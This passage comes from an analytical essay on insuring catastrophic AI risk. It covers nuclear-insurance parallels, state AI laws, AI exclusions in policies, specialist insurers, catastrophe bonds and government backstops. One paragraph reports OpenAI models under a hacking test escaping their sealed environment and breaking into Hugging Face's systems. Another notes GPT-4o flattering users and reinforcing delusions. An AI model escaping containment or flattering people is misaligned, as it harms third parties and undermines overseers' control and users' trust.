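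None of this prevented the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, whose operator had liability cover from the pool. Trout concedes this point to sceptics but notes that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurers. The industry changed more after the accident, when operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells only to the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Serious incidents have since become more than ten times rarer.

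Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised the same plants throughout and can revoke their licences. The industry's institute has relied on that power. It once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the commission. Scholars whom Trout cites also argue that the threat of stricter regulation keeps the companies cooperating. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that insurers can supplement strong public regulation, but not that they can replace it.

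Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried a proposal to avoid insurance premiums by making frontier developers jointly liable for any catastrophe that one of them couldn't pay for, so that they would monitor each other. Congress did something similar for reactor operators in 1975, with payments due only after an accident. But Trout observes that the operators did not organise to police one another until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

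Nuclear insurance is a closer match for frontier AI than cyber insurance is, because it has few policyholders. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the United States has fewer than a hundred working power reactors. Insurers can send engineers to every nuclear plant, but not to thousands of small companies with $20,000 cyber policies. However, with so few customers, insurers have few claims to learn from and collect few premiums to pay for a disaster. After inflation, the nuclear pool offers little more cover than it did in 1957. Unlike reactors, which run for decades with much the same design, AI models are also replaced within months.

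The nuclear mutual also differs from the one Trout proposes because it covers operators' own losses, such as damage to their plants, while the older pool covers what they owe to the public. A meltdown wrecks the reactor before it harms the neighbours, so the members of a nuclear mutual protect the public by protecting their own property. If a criminal used an AI model to make a weapon, the developer's property would be untouched. An AI mutual would have a financial reason to prevent such harm only to the extent that the law made its members pay the victims.

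### What the law requires so far

California came close to a law of this kind in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Among other things, the bill would have made some developers liable for harm caused by their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and makes large developers report their systems' risks and the safeguards they use. The act caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome the change from liability to reporting. Trout calls the act a step in the right direction but would have added clearer liability for catastrophes.

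New York and Illinois had also enacted safety laws for AI developers by August 2026, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Another Illinois bill would shield AI firms from liability for mass casualties, the opposite of Weil and Trout's approach, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

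Neither California nor Congress appears to have required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, and recent bills have favoured auditors. Connecticut's 2026 AI law lets the state approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot scheme. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits failed. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. The bill doesn't require insurance, but Weil argues that Congress could amend it to do so.

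## Who insures AI now, and who would pay for a catastrophe?

Most of the insurance that would pay for an AI failure today is in policies that don't mention AI. For example, a company's general liability policy covers injury and damage the company causes to others, whether or not a chatbot was involved. Insurers call this silent cover. AI agents are systems that take actions, such as placing orders or changing software, with little human oversight. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to them was silent, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells an alternative to silent cover. But Abraham and Sharkey, who think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, also point out that ordinary policies already pay some AI claims.

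An insurer that has never asked about a customer's AI is in effect charging a flat premium, as in the breach example, and a flat premium gives nobody a reason to be more careful.

### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 1, 2026, they have been able to add the office's exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, damage and defamation arising out of generative AI. A narrower one removes only the category of cover that includes defamation.

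Insurers generally need a state regulator's approval to change their policy wording. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions, most of them using Verisk's templates. By April 2026, state commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests. Some insurers wrote their own terms. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because the person suing it mentioned AI in the complaint.

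Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. More exclusions may follow, since Verisk confirmed in July that it was considering some for AI agents.

CSIS reproduces a table that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. For example, an employment policy still covers losses from a biased hiring tool, which a cyber policy was never meant to cover.

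An exclusion doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, because a business that must pay for its own AI failures has more reason to prevent them than one with a policy that covers them without saying so. This holds only if the business knows about the exclusion and has enough money at stake. But exclusions also rule out using insurance to regulate the risk of those losses.

### What the specialists sell

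A few firms now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as inaccurate answers and breaches of regulations. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers larger businesses against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay when an AI tool's accuracy falls below an agreed level.

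Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while insurers pay the claims. Its backers are two insurers in the Lloyd's market. Armilla judges the customers, but it has less to lose from a bad judgment than its backers do.

AIUC makes its cover conditional on certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it writes itself. Outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. The standard is unusually specific. To reduce hallucinations, or false statements that an AI system presents as fact, it calls for filters that check whether an answer has support and for citations that users can see. An agent must also pass an outside evaluation. ISO 42001, a more general international standard for managing AI, has no requirement specific to hallucinations and lets organisations define their own checks. Trout and colleagues, who make this comparison and disclose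 their conflict of interest, concede that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the alternatives and changes more often.

Good results in these tests don't show that certified agents cause fewer losses. As with cyber insurance, showing that would require comparing certified businesses with similar uncertified ones. AIUC's own claims can't provide that comparison if it insures only certified businesses. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026, so even a good record so far would cover only a short period.

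These products mainly serve businesses that use AI or build on it, though ElevenLabs also trains its own models. A limit of $50 million is far too small for a frontier developer.

### What frontier developers hold

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged it, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover frontier model developers.

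Anthropic gave investors a similar warning a year later, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on October 26, 2026. A company files this disclosure before selling shares to the public. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The filing adds that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic's insurance had already fallen short in an ordinary legal dispute, when it did not fully pay for the company's $1.5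 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Anthropic can pay a large amount itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, but the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

Developers pass some of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The large developers protect customers against copyright claims, but that protection doesn't cover deaths, discrimination or fraud.

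People with no contract are in a different position. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case. An ordinary cyber policy might not pay for such a break-in either. Some policies refer to the actions of a "user", and if that means an employee or contractor, an AI agent acting on its own may not be covered.

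### Why one cause can ruin an insurer

Kalinich attributes the shortage of cover to the risk that a single mistake by an AI provider could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. That risk matters more than the size of the average loss.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3.1 claims. Suppose instead that all the losses have a single cause with a 1% chance of occurring each year.

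| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $3 million | About $100 million |
| Most years | $7 million to $13 million | Nothing |
| A one-in-100 bad year | About $18 million | $1 billion |

With $20 million, the insurer with independent losses would be unable to pay all its claims in fewer than one year in 500. The other insurer needs $1 billion to be sure of paying. If investors want 5% a year for committing that money, the insurer must pay them $50 million a year, or $50,000 per policy, five times the expected loss of $10,000. Selling more policies makes the first insurer's results steadier relative to its premiums, but it only increases the second insurer's loss in a bad year.

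AI losses would probably fall between these extremes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, so a flaw in one model could reach thousands of policyholders. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, found that it was flattering users and reinforcing some of their delusions, and reversed the change a week later. Many software developers keep a second provider's model as a backup, which helps when a model stops working but helps less when it gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

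Trout and colleagues report that insurers control this risk by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions and excluding events such as a large outage at a model provider. A specialist policy may therefore cover a mistake by one business's agent but not a failure of the model that thousands of agents use.

### What cyber insurers did after NotPetya

Cyber insurance has already been through something similar. In June 2017, the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, but its property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, before the state's Supreme Court heard the case.

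Much of the argument was about policies not written with hacking in mind. In 2019, Lloyd's told its insurers to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses. In 2022, it told them to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their dedicated cyber policies, starting in March 2023. These rules clarified what insurers would pay for and protected them from ruin, but left policyholders to bear some of the largest losses.

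The exclusions also weakened, but didn't remove, insurers' reason to prevent such attacks, since offline backups help against state hackers as well as criminals. CSIS argues that cyber losses were easier to contain than AI losses will be, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But NotPetya did spread from company to company, so the difference is one of degree.

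### How much of a catastrophe would an insurer pay for?

If a frontier model had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm, the expected harm would be $500 million a year. Under a policy with a $2 billion limit, the minimum in Trout's proposed mandate, the insurer's expected payout would be only 0.1% of $2 billion, or $2 million a year. A safety measure that halved the chance of the disaster would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $1 million. That saving would justify a premium discount of at most $1 million a year.

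The developer has a much stronger reason to reduce the risk, because its own money is at stake. If a court could make it pay $131 billion, its expected loss without insurance would be $131 million a year, and the same measure would save it about $65 million. That is still far less than the harm prevented, because the developer is judgment-proof for the largest disasters, meaning it couldn't pay for them in full. A $2 billion policy doesn't fix this, because it covers losses the developer could already pay. Such a policy would do more for a developer with little money, or for victims who would otherwise have to compete with a bankrupt developer's other creditors.

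Insurers could still help by inspecting developers and setting conditions. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) predicts that mandatory insurance would prevent AI catastrophes, possibly better than public institutions now can, partly because developers couldn't switch to a more lenient insurer. But an insurer would focus on the losses it would have to pay. If there were also a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster, the insurer's expected loss from it under the same policy would be $20 million a year, ten times its expected loss from the larger disaster. It would sensibly concentrate on the smaller disaster, and the public would gain protection from the larger one only where the same precautions prevent both.

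### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply money that insurers lack. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly return, or coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose whatever is used. They get the rest back when the bond ends.

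The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, making the coupon 10 to 14%. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the 2%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the resulting $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

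If a bond only transferred the loss, any effect it had on developers would be to make them less careful. The proposal therefore ties each developer's coupon to an independent safety score. The money at stake would be small at first. If five developers shared $500 million of cover equally, and the safest paid 10% while the least safe paid 14%, the difference would be $4 million a year. By the proposal's estimate, frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. The audits and public disclosure that investors would need might have more effect than the discount.

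Victims would be more certain of payment than under many other arrangements, because the money is already there. How soon they were paid would depend on what triggers the payment. Waiting for a court's judgment is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of resources, is quicker, but the payment may not match the harm.

AI Frontiers argues that even a failed bond sale would be informative, since it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers assume. But the sale could also fail because investors can't judge the risk at all. Trout and colleagues object that someone must still do the expensive work of assessing the developer before investors can price the bond. They also note that such bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

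### Government backstops

Trout and colleagues suggest a three-layer scheme modelled on American nuclear insurance. As CSIS describes the AI version, private insurers would pay about the first $500 million of a disaster, the industry would jointly pay the next tens of billions, and the government would act as a backstop. Suppose the industry's layer is $20 billion and five developers share it equally. Each would owe up to $4 billion for a rival's disaster, so each would have a substantial reason to watch how its rivals behave. In the $500 billion example, though, the private and industry layers together would cover only about 4% of the harm.

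The effect on the developer that causes the disaster depends on whether the law also limits its liability, as the nuclear law does. If the developer could lose at most its $4 billion share, its expected loss from the $500 billion disaster would fall from $131 million to $4 million a year. It would then have much less reason to protect victims, although they would be more likely to get paid.

Trout and colleagues answer that the government would end up paying for a national disaster anyway, because it could not credibly refuse to help. If it promises help in advance, it can ask for security measures, disclosure or fees in return. They also suggest that the government could give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce. These ideas could well make developers more careful, but the security requirements would be public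 regulation attached to an insurance scheme. CSIS adds that reactors are at known locations, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and officials would have to decide which losses belonged to the same disaster.

Terrorism insurance offers a simpler model. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Some loans required the cover, so construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares insurers' losses from large attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. This brought insurers back to the market, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. CSIS prefers the nuclear model. It wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but wait to settle the details until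 better loss data is available. It also wants the law to define in advance which AI events count, to avoid another dispute like Merck's.

The terrorism model fits businesses that use AI better than it fits developers. The owner of an office tower is a possible victim of terrorism and can do little to prevent an attack, whereas a frontier developer may cause the disaster and has more control over the risk than anyone else. A federal scheme could compensate businesses and the public, then recover the money from the responsible developer. Victims would not have to wait for a lawsuit, and the developer could still lose everything it owned. The threat of recovery would add no further deterrent once the harm exceeded the developer's assets, so the government would also need direct regulation or penalties imposed before a catastrophe, such as the punitive damages for near misses that Weil proposes.
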